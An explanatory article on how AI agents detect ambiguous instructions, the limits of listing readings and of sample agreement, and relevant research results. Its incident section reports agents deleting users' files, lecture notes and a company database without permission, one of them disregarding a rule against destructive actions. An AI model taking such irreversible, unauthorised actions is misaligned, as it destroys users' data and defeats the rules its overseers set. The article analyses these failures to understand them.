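# Readings an AI agent never lists: the blind spot in checking instructions for ambiguity

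## How does an agent check an instruction for more than one reading?

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) defines an AI agent as an AI system with tools that let it act, for instance by running code, calling other software or sending messages to other agents. An agent is usually built around a large language model, which has learned from a very large body of text how to continue text. The model reads the user's instruction, chooses a tool, reads the result, and chooses again until it finishes the job or stops to ask.

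Instructions in everyday language nearly always leave something unsaid. A chatbot that misunderstands its user gives a useless answer, but an agent may already have deleted the files. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) warns that a premature tool action can be irreversible. Still, developers don't want agents that ask about everything. OpenAI's Model Spec (2025) sets out how the company's models should behave. It tells an assistant to work out which of its actions depend on assumptions about the user's intent, and to ask where appropriate. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* adds that an agent should fill in missing details itself, as long as it carefully controls its effects on the world.

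Agents already stop to ask users questions. Anthropic sampled 500,000 completed turns of its coding agent, Claude Code, and had Claude classify the reasons it stopped. The agent stopped to have the user choose between proposed approaches in 35% of cases, and to clarify a vague or incomplete request in 13%.

### Readings, ambiguity and underspecification

In an invented example, a user with 1,200 contacts tells an agent to "remove the duplicate contacts". Two entries might count as duplicates because they share a name or because they share an email address. Each of these is a *reading* of the instruction, meaning a statement of which outcomes would satisfy it in context. The *intended reading* is the one the user had in mind. The *acted-on reading* is the one the agent's actions carry out, even if the agent never stated it. If the agent deletes entries whose names match, it has acted on the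 name reading, whether or not it considered any other.

*Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs* (Kobalczyk, Astorga and colleagues, 2025) puts the same idea in terms of sets. Let $H$ be all the solutions that meet the stated requirements, and $H^*$ the solutions the user would accept. The task is ambiguous when $H$ contains everything in $H^*$ and at least one other solution. An address book that has lost one of two entries for "Maria Garcia" meets the wording of the request, but the user will probably not accept it if the two entries belong to different people.

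Philosophers of language use "ambiguity" more narrowly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ambiguity* (2011) reserves the term for words or sentences that have several meanings, as "bat" does. A sentence can also be ambiguous because its words can be grouped in more than one way. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (Saparina and Lapata, 2025) gives the example "Show horror films and thrillers with a 20M budget". The budget may apply to both genres or only to thrillers, and each grouping yields a different database query.

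Underspecification differs from ambiguity in that the meaning is clear but leaves a detail open. If someone with sisters in New York, Kingston and Toronto says "I am going to visit one of my sisters", no word is ambiguous, but the listener does not know which city the speaker will visit. Context often fills such gaps. In the encyclopedia entry's example, "I ordered filet mignon" does not specify cooked or raw, but a customer will object to raw meat in a restaurant and not at a butcher's. "Remove the duplicate contacts" is mostly a case of underspecification, because the problem is less the word "duplicate" than the unstated test for whether two contacts are the same.

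AI researchers draw the line between ambiguity and underspecification differently, and their papers don't all agree. Kobalczyk and colleagues count any gap between $H$ and $H^*$ as ambiguity. *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) calls a request semantically ambiguous when it has several valid interpretations that each lead to a complete result, and underspecified when it lacks information without which nobody could do the task. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) similarly defines underspecification as missing information that would keep an expert from producing a successful solution. The contacts request would count as ambiguous under *LHAW*'s definition, because the agent can finish the job with either reading.

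For an agent about to act, the label matters less than whether the readings lead to different results. But the philosophers' distinction does affect how hard the readings are to list. A word has a handful of dictionary senses and a sentence has a handful of parses, but no similar list exists for what a request leaves out. Mitsui (2026), in *Pinning Decisions Before Failure*, gives small examples from programming. A request for a function that finds the smallest number in a list does not settle whether the function may reorder the list, and a request for "the n-th term" does not settle whether counting starts at zero or one. Mitsui does not consider these gaps defects, because "a requirement that settled every such question would be the program".

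An agent also doesn't need to ask about every detail an instruction leaves open. *Position* (2026), which argues against letting natural language fully replace formal languages, distinguishes details on which the speaker has a preference, perhaps an unspoken one, from details the speaker doesn't care about. A user who asks for "any reasonable color scheme" has said that several outcomes are acceptable. An agent that still asks which color to use is *over-asking*, which means asking the user about a choice that the instruction or its context already settles.

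### The divergence check

Several research systems share a procedure in outline, though they differ a good deal in the details. Call it the *divergence check*:

1. List readings $r_1, \dots, r_n$ of the instruction in its context.
2. For each reading, work out what the agent would do and what state of affairs $o(r_i)$ that would leave behind.
3. Compare the results.
4. If $o(r_1) = \dots = o(r_n)$, act. If the results differ, ask the user a question whose answer separates them, strike out the readings that the answer excludes, and go back to step 2. If nobody is there to answer, stop before the step at which the results part ways.

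In step 3, the agent compares the results of the readings, which avoids many pointless questions. Saparina and Lapata call a question ambiguous only if its interpretations lead to different answers. If every pair of contacts with the same name had also shared an email address, and vice versa, the two readings of "duplicate" would have picked out the same entries and the agent would have had no reason to ask which was meant.

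Pu and colleagues applied this kind of comparison to whole tasks. They deleted information from well-specified tasks, had agents attempt each reduced task several times, and recorded the end state of each attempt as a list of checkpoints passed or failed. If some attempts succeeded and all ended in the same state, they classed the gap as benign, because the agents could evidently infer what was missing. If some succeeded but the end states varied, they classed it as divergent. This method misses any difference between attempts that the checkpoints don't record.

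An agent needs a separate procedure for checking instructions, rather than being left to ask whenever it is unsure, partly because models that can see an ambiguity often fail to act on it. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) reports that the same model can show different levels of awareness of ambiguity depending on whether the prompt tells it to answer a question or analyze it. Vijayvargiya and colleagues gave coding agents shortened versions of 500 real software issues and a simulated user who had the full text. Without an explicit prompt to interact, the agents mostly went ahead without asking. When the prompt made them ask, their success improved by up to 74%. Those models were from 2024 and 2025, and Anthropic's figures suggest that newer agents ask more readily. More thinking does not obviously fix the problem. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*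 (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) found that ordinary reasoning agents asked for fewer clarifications as their reasoning effort increased, apparently because they spent the extra effort on composing a better answer.

### Two ways to make the list

The most direct way to do step 1 is to have the model write out the readings in words. Saparina and Lapata trained a small model to do this, pairing each interpretation with its answer and allowing at most five pairs. On ambiguous questions, training rewarded the model for the share of known valid answers its list included. On clear questions, it penalized spurious extras. Five pairs were enough for their main test sets, where ambiguous questions averaged a little over two valid answers and never had more than four. The model writes the pairs one after another, so each new reading is conditioned on the earlier ones. Saparina and Lapata found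 that this gave more varied lists than drawing answers independently.

The other way is to produce several complete plans or programs for the same instruction and group them by what they do, without ever putting a reading into words. *ClarifyGPT* (2023) is an early version for code. A model writes several programs for one request, and the system runs them on the same test inputs. If the outputs differ, the system treats the request as ambiguous and sorts the programs into groups, each of which stands in for a reading. *Choose, Don't Label* (2026) describes a method that turns such groups into multiple-choice answers for the user. The choices are meant to be exhaustive, but they cover only the behaviors of the candidate programs.

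Sampling also helps an agent decide what to ask. In the method of Kobalczyk and colleagues, the model drafts a set of candidate solutions and a set of candidate questions, works out how each solution would answer each question, and picks the question that splits the candidates most evenly. If $p_k$ is the share of candidates that give the $k$-th answer, the score of a question is

$$-\sum_k p_k \log_2 p_k .$$

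With twenty candidates, a yes-or-no question that splits them ten and ten scores 1 bit, while one that splits them nineteen and one scores about 0.29. In a guessing game about animals, questions chosen by this score led to the right animal sooner than questions the model generated without using the score. The method weights all candidates equally. It did markedly worse when the researchers weighted them by the model's own probabilities, which they attributed to bias in those probabilities.

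Samples can differ for reasons other than an ambiguous instruction. Kobalczyk and colleagues distinguish a model's uncertainty from the ambiguity of the task. A model may write five different programs because the request is open, or because the problem is hard and four of the programs are wrong. Having the model write out its readings avoids some of this problem, because a person can inspect them, but the model's later actions may not match what it wrote.

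Mitsui's method borrows from both approaches. The model first names a point that the request leaves open. It then writes two throwaway programs intended to differ only on that point, and the system runs both to confirm that some input produces different results. The user sees the two results and picks one. Mitsui prefers this to sampling repeatedly and looking for disagreement, because samples from one model can all reflect the same reading.

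### When a difference is worth a question

An agent using a strict divergence check asks whenever results differ at all, which becomes a burden on long jobs. Pu and colleagues count three drawbacks of asking, which are the interruption itself, the delay while the agent waits, and the loss of trust when questions pile up. They found that GPT-5.2 asked too much and the Gemini models of the time asked too little. Asking can still help a lot. In one of their test sets, with two pieces of information removed from each task, Claude Opus 4.5 completed 38.7% of tasks on its own and 41.9 percentage points more when it could ask.

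Nguyen-Hien and colleagues handle the trade-off with decision theory. Their system, REVOIR, has a model write several hypotheses about what the user wants (five in their question-answering tests) and weights each by how well it fits the conversation. It scores a proposed action under every hypothesis, then simulates the user's answer to a question and estimates how much that answer would improve the next action. It asks the question only if the value of asking, minus the burden on the user, exceeds the value of acting now.

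Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the agent handling the contacts request gives the email reading a weight of 0.6 and the name reading 0.4, and that a correct clean-up is worth 1 and a wrong one 0. Acting at once on the likelier reading is worth 0.6. Asking first is worth $1 - c$, where $c$ is the value lost by asking, so the agent should ask if $c$ is below 0.4. If a wrong deletion does real damage and is worth $-5$, acting at once is worth $0.6 \times 1 + 0.4 \times (-5) = -1.4$, and the agent should ask unless $c$ is more than 2.4. Higher stakes therefore justify questions that would otherwise be a nuisance. An easy way to correct mistakes afterwards weakens the case for asking, and REVOIR asked less when the simulated user could correct it afterwards.

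The approach seems to work well where the researchers tried it. On simulated cooking tasks with hidden user preferences, REVOIR satisfied 56–59% of the preferences when it had examples of other users to draw on, against 44% for a model trained specifically to ask questions, and it asked about a fifth as many. But the weights add up to one across the listed hypotheses, so a reading that is not on the list gets a weight of zero, however likely it is.

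### The check on the address book

In the invented example, the agent writes down two readings of "remove the duplicate contacts": same name and same email address. It searches the 1,200 entries and finds 90 pairs that share a name and 70 pairs that share an email address. Under either reading, it would delete one entry from each pair. At least 20 of the pairs that share a name don't share an email address, so the agent would delete different contacts depending on the reading. It asks the user whether to go by name or by email. The user answers "email", and the agent deletes 70 entries.

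This is a good result for one short question. Acting on the name reading could have deleted a contact who only shares a name with someone else, and the agent could not have learned which test the user preferred by searching the address book. The user did not have to foresee the problem when typing the request. The counts show the user how much the readings differ, and the user can choose between them with one word.

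But the answer "email" only chooses between the two readings the agent listed. The user may have meant one it didn't list, perhaps that the agent should merge the two entries in each pair and keep the details from both.

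## In what ways can the reading that matters be missing?

The user in the contacts example answered the agent's question truthfully. They did want it to find duplicates by email address, but they wanted it to merge the two entries in each pair. Both of the agent's readings took "remove" to mean "delete", so even after asking, it deleted 70 entries, 25 of which held notes that the user had written down nowhere else.

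An agent's *listed readings* are the ones it writes out or samples before acting. A *missing reading* is one that matters to the outcome but isn't listed. Here, the missing reading was to merge the pairs that share an email address. Merging fits the user's words about as well as deleting does, since both leave an address book without duplicates. Both also leave 1,130 entries, so an agent that checked its work by counting them would find nothing wrong.

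The user's answer could not have exposed the gap, because a user would say "email" whether they wanted a merge or a deletion. The question may even have done some harm, since someone who gets a careful question with exact counts can easily suppose that the agent has thought through the rest of the job too.

If the agent had listed the merge reading, the same check would have found 25 pairs in which merging and deleting leave different notes, and the agent would have asked about them.

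### What a passed check proves

The divergence check protects the user only if several conditions hold. Let $r^*$ be the reading the user intended and $r_a$ the reading the agent acts on. The agent doesn't know the result $o(r_i)$ of each reading in advance, so it estimates each result as $\hat{o}(r_i)$ and compares the estimates.

Suppose the estimates all agree and the agent acts. The user gets the intended result, $o(r_a) = o(r^*)$, if four conditions hold:

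1. The intended reading $r^*$ is on the list.
2. The acted-on reading $r_a$ is on the list.
3. Each line of the list expresses only one reading.
4. The estimates are right, so that $\hat{o}(r_i) = o(r_i)$ for every listed reading.

Because the estimates are equal, condition 4 implies that the real results of the listed readings are equal too. By conditions 1 and 2, $o(r^*)$ and $o(r_a)$ are among those results, so they are the same. Condition 3 ensures that each line on the list has a single result to estimate. After the user answers a question, the same reasoning applies to the readings that remain.

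An agent can break one of these conditions and, by luck, do no harm. If none of the 70 deleted entries had contained any extra information, leaving out the merge reading would not have harmed the user.

### Where the list falls short

Condition 1 fails when the *intended reading is absent*. Suppose the user regards two entries as duplicates if they share a phone number, and the agent asks whether to match them by name or by email. The user sees that neither choice is right and can answer "phone number". The agent can recover easily if it accepts answers outside the choices it offered. A fixed menu without a "neither" option would push the user to pick a wrong reading.

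Recovery is much harder when the listed readings all rest on a *shared assumption*, because comparing them cannot bring it into question. The name and email readings differ in how the agent finds duplicates, but under both it deletes them, so it asked only about how to find them. To save the notes, the user would have had to say, unprompted, that "remove" did not mean "delete", with no reason to think the agent had taken it that way.

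Whenever the intended reading is absent, the listed readings share at least the assumption that the user didn't mean it, so it is more useful to ask whether the list varies on the point where the intended reading differs. The agent's list varied on the test for duplicates, so the phone number was one more option on a point the agent had already raised. The list did not vary on what to do with a duplicate. A longer list would not necessarily have helped, because the agent could have added phone number, postal address and employer and ended up with five readings that all delete duplicates.

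The agent's plan to delete one entry from each pair also breaks condition 3, because *one wording covers two readings*. The agent could keep the newer entry or the fuller one, and the results differ when the older entry holds the notes. If the user could mean any of three tests (name, email or phone number) and any of three treatments (merge, keep the newer entry or keep the fuller one), there are nine readings. The agent's two lines combine four of these into two and omit the other five.

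A user who reviews such a list may not notice the problem, because they can easily read a vague line as the version they prefer. Sampled programs have an advantage because a program that deletes one entry from a pair has to specify which one.

Condition 2 fails when the *acted-on reading is absent*, meaning that the agent acts on a reading it never listed. Say the user answers "email", and the agent writes a script that compares only the part of each address before the @ sign. The script treats the "info@" addresses of two unrelated companies as the same and deletes one of them. The agent listed the right test and the user chose it, but the agent carried out a different one.

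Willison (2025) quotes a real case that may belong here, in which Claude Code deleted most of a user's Mac. According to Claude's later diagnosis from the log, the agent ran a command to delete three folders named "tests", "patches" and "plan", but the command ended in `~/`, the user's entire home folder.

A stray character in a command can count as a reading the agent acted on, even if the agent never had that reading in mind. This broad definition is useful because it covers slips that an agent will miss if it compares its readings only in words, but may catch if it works out the result from the exact command it is about to run.

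An agent can also list a reading but *work out its effects wrongly*, which breaks condition 4. For example, the user's address book may sync with a directory that 30 colleagues share, so an agent that believes it is deleting 70 entries for one person deletes them for everyone. Strictly, the agent is missing a fact about the system, not a reading. The case still belongs with the others because the check can pass without the agent ever comparing the real result with anything. The agent can look up synchronization in the software's settings, but it can't look up the user's unspoken wish for a merge unless the user has left some trace of it.

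These categories overlap. The contacts failure, for example, is both an absent intended reading and a shared assumption. When a case fits two categories, the more specific one is usually more helpful because it shows what the agent should have varied or checked.

### Failures that a longer list would not fix

Suppose the user had written "merge the duplicates and keep all my notes", and the agent had deleted the 70 entries anyway. The user would have lost the same 25 notes, but no reading would have been missing. The agent would have had the right reading and disregarded it, so listing more readings would not have helped.

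It can be hard to tell whether an agent ignored an instruction or misread it. If the user had written "merge the duplicates, don't delete anything", the two parts would have seemed to conflict, because merging two entries normally involves deleting one of them. An agent that then deleted entries might have ignored the ban, or might have read it more narrowly than the user meant.

An agent may also list the merge reading and then drop it as unlikely. This is a judgment about probability, and higher stakes can still change the decision. Take values like those in the earlier calculation, with a correct clean-up worth 1, a wrong deletion worth $-5$ and a question costing 0.1. After the user has answered "email", let $p$ be the weight that the agent gives to merging. Deleting at once is worth

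$$(1 - p) \times 1 + p \times (-5) = 1 - 6p,$$

and asking is worth 0.9. The agent should therefore ask if $p$ is above $1/60$, or about 1.7%. If a wrong deletion were worth $-100$, a weight of about 0.1% would be enough. With the merge reading off the list, $p$ is zero and no stakes are high enough to prompt a question.

A model may leave out a reading that it is able to state, and that reading is then missing from the divergence check.

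### Three incidents from 2026

In 2026, news outlets reported on several AI agents that had deleted data their users wanted to keep. None of the three cases below closely resembles the contacts example, and the reports don't describe an agent that listed readings before acting. The cases therefore can't show a divergence check failing, but they can show what such a check would have needed to prevent the damage.

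Three incidents also can't show how common each kind of failure is. If an agent loses 25 notes because it acted on a sensible reading that its user didn't mean, the loss probably won't make the news the way a database wiped in seconds does, and the user may not find out for months.

In September, a developer wrote on Reddit that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds. The developer later deleted the post, according to TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*. *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов* (Antipov, 2026) gives a detailed account. The developer had asked the agent to update a mirror (a second copy) of the project. The agent found that the existing script couldn't update the mirror in place, so it wrote its own script to delete the old copy.

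That copy contained 614 Windows junctions, which look like ordinary folders but lead to folders elsewhere on the disk. According to the developer's analysis, the script followed the junctions into the live project and deleted what it found there. It also damaged the project's local history, and the developer had no up-to-date copy elsewhere. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* describes the job as rebuilding a testing environment, which could be the same copy.

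The best explanation for this incident is a missing fact about the system: the agent didn't know that the old copy contained junctions, which are links to other folders. A divergence check on "update the mirror" might have listed two readings, changing the old copy file by file or deleting it and making a new one. If the agent took the junctions for ordinary folders, it would have expected the same fresh mirror either way and gone ahead. A reading was arguably missing too, since the developer never agreed to any deletion, but losing only the old mirror would have mattered little because the agent was about to replace it. The agent could have found the junctions by searching the old copy for links before deleting it.

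The only evidence for this is one developer's account. The script logged 55,550 deleted files, of which 7,332 belonged to the old mirror, and the developer took the other 48,218 to be live files. Antipov notes that no one has independently confirmed the scale. The explanation doesn't depend on the exact number, though, because a deletion script that treats links as folders would do this kind of damage in any project with such links.

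The April incident involved PocketOS, a startup that makes software for car-rental businesses. Mallett (2026), in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized*, reports that the company had given a routine task to Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The agent found a credential mismatch, a problem with the login details that one system uses to reach another, and tried to fix it by deleting the storage volume that held the company's database. The deletion took nine seconds. The outage lasted 30 hours, and PocketOS recovered its data two days later.

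When the founder, Jer Crane, asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that "you never asked me to delete anything" and that it should have asked first or found a non-destructive solution. It also listed the safety rules it had broken. Mallett reports that the agent had ignored a safeguard against taking destructive or irreversible actions without explicit permission.

The best explanation here seems to be that the agent simply disregarded its rules. A model's account of its own mistake, written afterwards on request, is weak evidence of what led to the mistake. But there is separate evidence that the rules existed. In HotHardware's *Claude AI Agent Confesses to Wiping a Company's Entire Database*, Crane says they match both PocketOS's own rules for the project and Cursor's documented system prompt (the standing instructions that come with the tool). If the agent had followed those rules,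 it would have stopped to ask before the deletion, however it read the task.

A missing fact may have contributed. The agent also admitted to guessing, in a line that Tom's Guide used as its article's title, *'I guessed instead of verifying'*. If the agent wrongly believed the volume was disposable, it may not have thought the rule applied. That would somewhat weaken the case that it disregarded the rule, but deleting a storage volume is destructive on almost any understanding of the word, and the agent had no permission to do it.

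No sensible list of readings for a routine task would have included "delete the database", so the reading the agent acted on was presumably absent. But its absence explains little when a rule already told the agent to ask. The case does show a timing problem, because the agent turned to deletion after it ran into an obstacle, as Claude Code did in September. A check of the instruction at the start would have come too early to include either deletion, so an agent would need to repeat the check whenever it changes its plan.

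The November incident is the hardest to explain. William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to update the page numbers in old notes for a course on constitutional law. PC Format's *„Masz prawo być zły”* (2026) reproduces his post saying that Claude had deleted a year of lecture notes and the current syllabus during lunch. When someone online asked about the instruction, Baude replied that it was simply to update the page numbers, according to Sina's *教授法学教授尝试利用Anthropic更新讲义页码，反被AI删除全年课堂笔记* (2026).

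Claude itself told Baude that it had accidentally deleted the syllabus for fall 2026 and all the 2023 class notes in the top-level folder. It also said that it had found one wrong page reference but had not edited the notes. Baude later recovered everything through Dropbox.

The intended reading was probably not missing. "Update the page numbers" is about as clear as everyday instructions get, and no sensible reading of it involves deleting a syllabus. There is also little evidence of disregard, since the reports don't mention a rule against deleting files. If no such rule were needed, every accidental deletion would count as disregard.

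At least two explanations remain. The agent may have meant to replace the old notes with corrected copies and deleted the originals first, acting on a reading that Baude had never seen. Or it may have misjudged a command's effects and run it on more files than it expected. The agent's own explanation, "carelessness", reported in Tom's Hardware's *Rogue Claude AI tasked with renumbering pages*, is consistent with both.

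The list of lost files slightly favors the second possibility. The current syllabus had no obvious connection with page numbers in old notes, and the class notes that disappeared were the ones in the top-level folder. A command may therefore have selected files by location rather than content. The commands Claude ran during Baude's lunch would probably settle the question.

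## Can agreement or sampling show that no reading is missing?

The agent that deleted 70 contacts could have looked for signs of the reading it missed by drafting, say, twenty complete plans for "remove the duplicate contacts". If all twenty plans deleted the same 70 entries, the agent might have concluded that the instruction was clear. If three of them each did something no other plan did, it might have suspected that there were more readings to find.

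Researchers have studied both kinds of inference, mostly with computer programs and quiz answers. Agreement is fairly weak evidence, and for some of the more accurate models it is almost no evidence. Counting the results that appear only once gives a better-founded estimate, but it estimates what else the model would produce, which can be quite different from what users mean.

### What disagreement proves

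A language model chooses each piece of text partly at random, so it often writes different programs for the same task. *Estimating Correctness Without Oracles in LLM-Based Code Generation* (Valentin, Madadi and colleagues, 2025) proves a simple relation between how often these programs disagree and how often they are wrong.

Let $f_1$ and $f_2$ be two programs that the model writes independently for the same task. Let $x$ be a random input and $f^*(x)$ the correct output. The error rate $E$ is the probability that a program gets the input wrong, and the disagreement $I$ is the probability that the two programs give different outputs:

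$$E = P\big(f_1(x) \neq f^*(x)\big), \qquad I = P\big(f_1(x) \neq f_2(x)\big).$$

If both programs are right about $x$, both outputs equal $f^*(x)$, so they equal each other. The outputs can therefore differ only when at least one program is wrong. The probability that at least one is wrong is no more than the sum of the two separate probabilities, $E + E$, and so

$$I \le 2E.$$

If two programs differ on 30% of inputs, for example, the error rate $E$ must be at least 15%. This bound is useful because an agent can measure the disagreement $I$ by running its own programs against each other, while measuring $E$ requires a correct program to compare with.

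But the inequality gives only a lower bound on $E$. If the model writes the same wrong program every time, $I = 0$ and $E = 1$.

In the contacts example, the minimum can be far below the true error rate. Suppose half of the agent's plans match entries by name and half by email. Two random plans then differ half the time, so $I = 0.5$ and the error rate must be at least 25%. But the user wanted a merge, so every plan was wrong and the true error rate was 100%. It would still have been 100% if all the plans had matched by email, and the agent would have seen no disagreement.

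Drawing more samples doesn't close this gap. If the disagreement is 5% or more, an agent that compares 59 fresh pairs of programs has at least a 95% chance of seeing a difference, because $0.95^{59}$ is just under 0.05. An agent that sees none can be fairly confident that $I$ is small, but $E$ could still be anything up to 1.

The proof also assumes that each input has only one correct output. Valentin and colleagues say their method never raises a false alarm, which is true under this assumption, but they also list ambiguous task descriptions among the threats to their results. If a user asks for "any reasonable color scheme" and half of the agent's designs are green and half blue, $I$ is 0.5 even though the user would accept all of them. The disagreement shows that the instruction leaves the color open, but the agent still has to work out whether the user cares which color it chooses.

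### How many errors disagreement catches

Valentin and colleagues tested the idea on 16 models from 2025 and earlier, using 426 short Python tasks from MBPP and 164 from HumanEval, two standard collections. Each model wrote ten programs per task, and the researchers compared their outputs on 1,000 automatically generated inputs. They had a correct program for every task, so they could count the errors that disagreement would have revealed. Among tasks with any errors, the programs disagreed on an average of 69% in MBPP and 66% in HumanEval.

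On tasks with no observed disagreement, the average error rate was 19% for MBPP, compared with 30% overall, and 5% for HumanEval, compared with 11% overall. Agreement was therefore informative, but a user is unlikely to consider a deletion safe if it has a 19% chance of being wrong.

Sampling more programs caught more errors, with diminishing returns. With GPT-4o, going from 10 programs per task to 50 raised the detection rate from 72% to 81% on MBPP and from 70% to 82% on HumanEval, at about five times the cost. On HumanEval, the rate was already 83% at 25 programs. More random sampling also helped. Some errors went undetected even with 50 programs, presumably because the model kept repeating them.

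The averages conceal large differences between models. These are the HumanEval results for three of them:

| Model | Average error rate | Share of tasks with errors that disagreement flagged | Error rate when the programs agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21.4% | 92% | 2.6% |
| GPT-4o | 9.3% | 70% | 4.6% |
| Claude 4 Opus | 6.3% | 30% | 6.0% |

Claude 4 Opus was the most accurate of the three, but agreement among its programs was the weakest evidence that they were correct. Its programs agreed on most tasks whether they were right or wrong, so learning that all ten agreed would lower a user's estimate of the error rate only from 6.3% to 6.0%. Llama's programs probably agreed mainly on the easy tasks, which would explain why their agreement was a better sign of correctness. The three models come in the same order on MBPP, where the error rates under agreement were 15%, 16% and 21%.

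Better models do not always agree on their mistakes. DeepSeek R1 was nearly as accurate as Claude 4 Opus on HumanEval, and disagreement flagged 75% of the tasks on which it made errors. All of these models are well behind the best ones of late 2026, so the exact rates are out of date.

### When a model repeats the same mistake

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied the errors that agreement hides. They asked models science and trivia questions and recorded each model's "greedy" answer, the one it gives when it always picks the most likely next piece of text. They then drew 15 more answers with some randomness. They called a wrong greedy answer a self-consistent error if all 15 others meant the same thing, and an inconsistent error otherwise.

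One of the detection methods they tested is *semantic entropy*, which measures how much a model's answers vary in meaning. It works in three steps:

1. Draw several answers to the same question. Tan and colleagues drew ten.
2. Put two answers in the same group if each implies the other, as judged by a language model.
3. Let $p_c$ be the share of answers in group $c$, and compute $-\sum_c p_c \log p_c$.

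Kobalczyk and colleagues use this formula to score questions. Ten answers with the same meaning give an entropy of zero, and a high value suggests the model is unsure.

Tan and colleagues scored each method by the probability that it would rank a random wrong answer as more suspicious than a random right one. A coin flip scores 0.5. Across four models and two sets of questions, semantic entropy scored between 0.82 and 0.92 on inconsistent errors and between 0.36 and 0.54 on self-consistent ones.

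The low scores follow partly from how the researchers chose the errors. An error counted as self-consistent only if all the samples agreed, so its entropy in a fresh draw will be close to zero. Right answers sometimes vary a little in meaning, which gives them higher entropy than the errors and can push the score below 0.5. The result is still a good reason not to treat low entropy as a sign of truth, but it doesn't show how common self-consistent errors are.

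*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports a test without this selection. It used questions about common misconceptions, which a model may have learned. Semantic entropy, calculated from five answers per question, scored 0.58. Wrong answers varied more than right ones on average, but the difference was too small to be very useful.

Tan and colleagues also counted errors in nine models with 1 to 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but about as many self-consistent errors or slightly more. A larger model would therefore make fewer errors in total, but resampling would expose a smaller share of them.

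*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) also found repeated errors by comparing runs that several people had made on the same graduate-level science questions. GPT-4.1 was confidently wrong for every person in 28% of cases, and for at least one person in 50%. Some of this confidence depended on the answer's position. When Ding shuffled the multiple-choice options, GPT-4.1's majority choice kept the same content for only 56% of questions. An agent that repeatedly picks from a numbered list of readings might likewise be choosing the same number rather than the same reading, so it would be sensible to shuffle the list between samples.

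Bahuguna's *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) tested small models on hard science problems. One Llama model was less accurate when its sampled answers agreed most than when they agreed least. Bahuguna could not explain this result.

Tan and colleagues had more success with a second model. Their basic method uses a probe, a small classifier trained on labelled examples to predict a model's errors from its internal activity. In the cross-model version, another model reads the question and the first model's answer, a second probe predicts errors from that model's activity, and a weighted average combines the two predictions. On self-consistent errors, this raised scores from 0.75–0.86 to 0.81–0.93 when the training and test questions came from the same collection.

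They tried this because different models often repeat different errors. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error as Qwen2.5-14B on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen made a self-consistent error. The Llama model is five times larger, so part of the difference may come from greater knowledge. *Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Estimation for Code Correctness Estimation* (2026) reports a similar pattern for programs, but these results don't settle how correlated models' errors are in general.

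### What reasoning changes

Many current models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) tested how this affects repeated mistakes. Althoubi used two sizes of Qwen3, which can run with reasoning on or off, and drew eight answers to each problem in both modes. Switching modes within the same model isolates the effect of reasoning, whereas a reasoning model and an ordinary one usually differ in training as well.

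The main measure was the probability that two wrong answers to the same problem coincide. If a model gives $n$ wrong answers to a problem, and $n_a$ of them are the particular answer $a$, this is

$$C = \sum_a \frac{n_a(n_a - 1)}{n(n-1)}.$$

If four of six wrong answers are identical and the other two are unique, $C = (4 \times 3)/(6 \times 5) = 0.4$.

With reasoning on, wrong answers matched each other more often in all ten comparisons (five sets of problems at two model sizes). The median increase in the match rate was 0.133. On one set of mathematics problems, the smaller model's rate rose from 0.379 to 0.509, so comparing two wrong answers would have exposed a mistake only 49% of the time, down from 62% without reasoning.

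Reasoning also makes a model more accurate, so the two modes get different problems wrong, and this could have produced the difference. Althoubi repeated the comparison using only problems on which both modes had given at least two wrong answers. Nine of the ten comparisons had enough such problems, and all nine still showed an increase, with a median of 0.124. The ten comparisons come from only two models of one family, but the pattern was broadly the same when Althoubi added four models from two other families.

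Wrong answers became much rarer at the same time. The share of problems on which fewer than half of the usable answers were correct fell from an average of 36.9% to 13.6%. Reasoning had a small net effect on majority voting, which takes the model's most common answer as final. Voting at first seemed to help about three times as much without reasoning, but Althoubi withdrew this claim because the reasoning models had less room to improve. On familiar kinds of problems, voting closed about a quarter of the remaining gap to perfect accuracy with or without reasoning.

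Agreement was also useful in this study. On Tan and colleagues' scale, where 0.5 is chance, it scored between 0.81 and 0.96 at distinguishing the Qwen3 models' right answers from wrong ones, with slightly lower scores when reasoning was on. An agent that reasons before it acts will probably make fewer mistakes, but its repeated attempts will probably reveal a smaller share of those that remain.

### From answers to readings

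These are all tests of answers. The right answer to a quiz question doesn't depend on who asks it, but two users can type the same instruction and mean different things. Suppose 70% of the people who type "remove the duplicate contacts" want deletion and 30% want a merge. An agent that always deletes picks the likelier reading every time and has a disagreement of zero, but its error rate is 30%. To lower that rate, it would need to know something about the particular user, not more facts about the world.

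The inequality also applies to instructions if $f^*$ stands for the result that this user wants. So does the logic of semantic entropy, since twenty plans that all delete the same entries have an entropy of zero however many users wanted a merge. The percentages don't carry over, because a test of trivia questions doesn't measure how often a model repeats the same wrong reading of an instruction.

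*Clarity Is Not Assumed* (2026) reports that ambiguous software requirements make models' programs vary more, both between models and between attempts by the same model. So when an agent's plans differ, ambiguity is a reasonable explanation.

In *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026), a model translated 64 requirements for a hemodialysis machine into formal logic, five times each. A solver (a program that checks logical formulas) compared the translations and, wherever two differed, produced a concrete situation that showed the difference. For example, two requirements set thresholds for flow rates of "0 to 200 mL/min" and "200 to 400 mL/min" without specifying which applies at exactly 200. After the system clarified the wording, all 320 translations agreed.

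This is an improvement, since an engineer can now see which rule applies at 200. But the translations would have agreed just as completely if the clarified text had put 200 in the wrong range. The agreement shows that the model consistently produces one reading, and only someone who knows how the machine should behave can confirm that it is correct.

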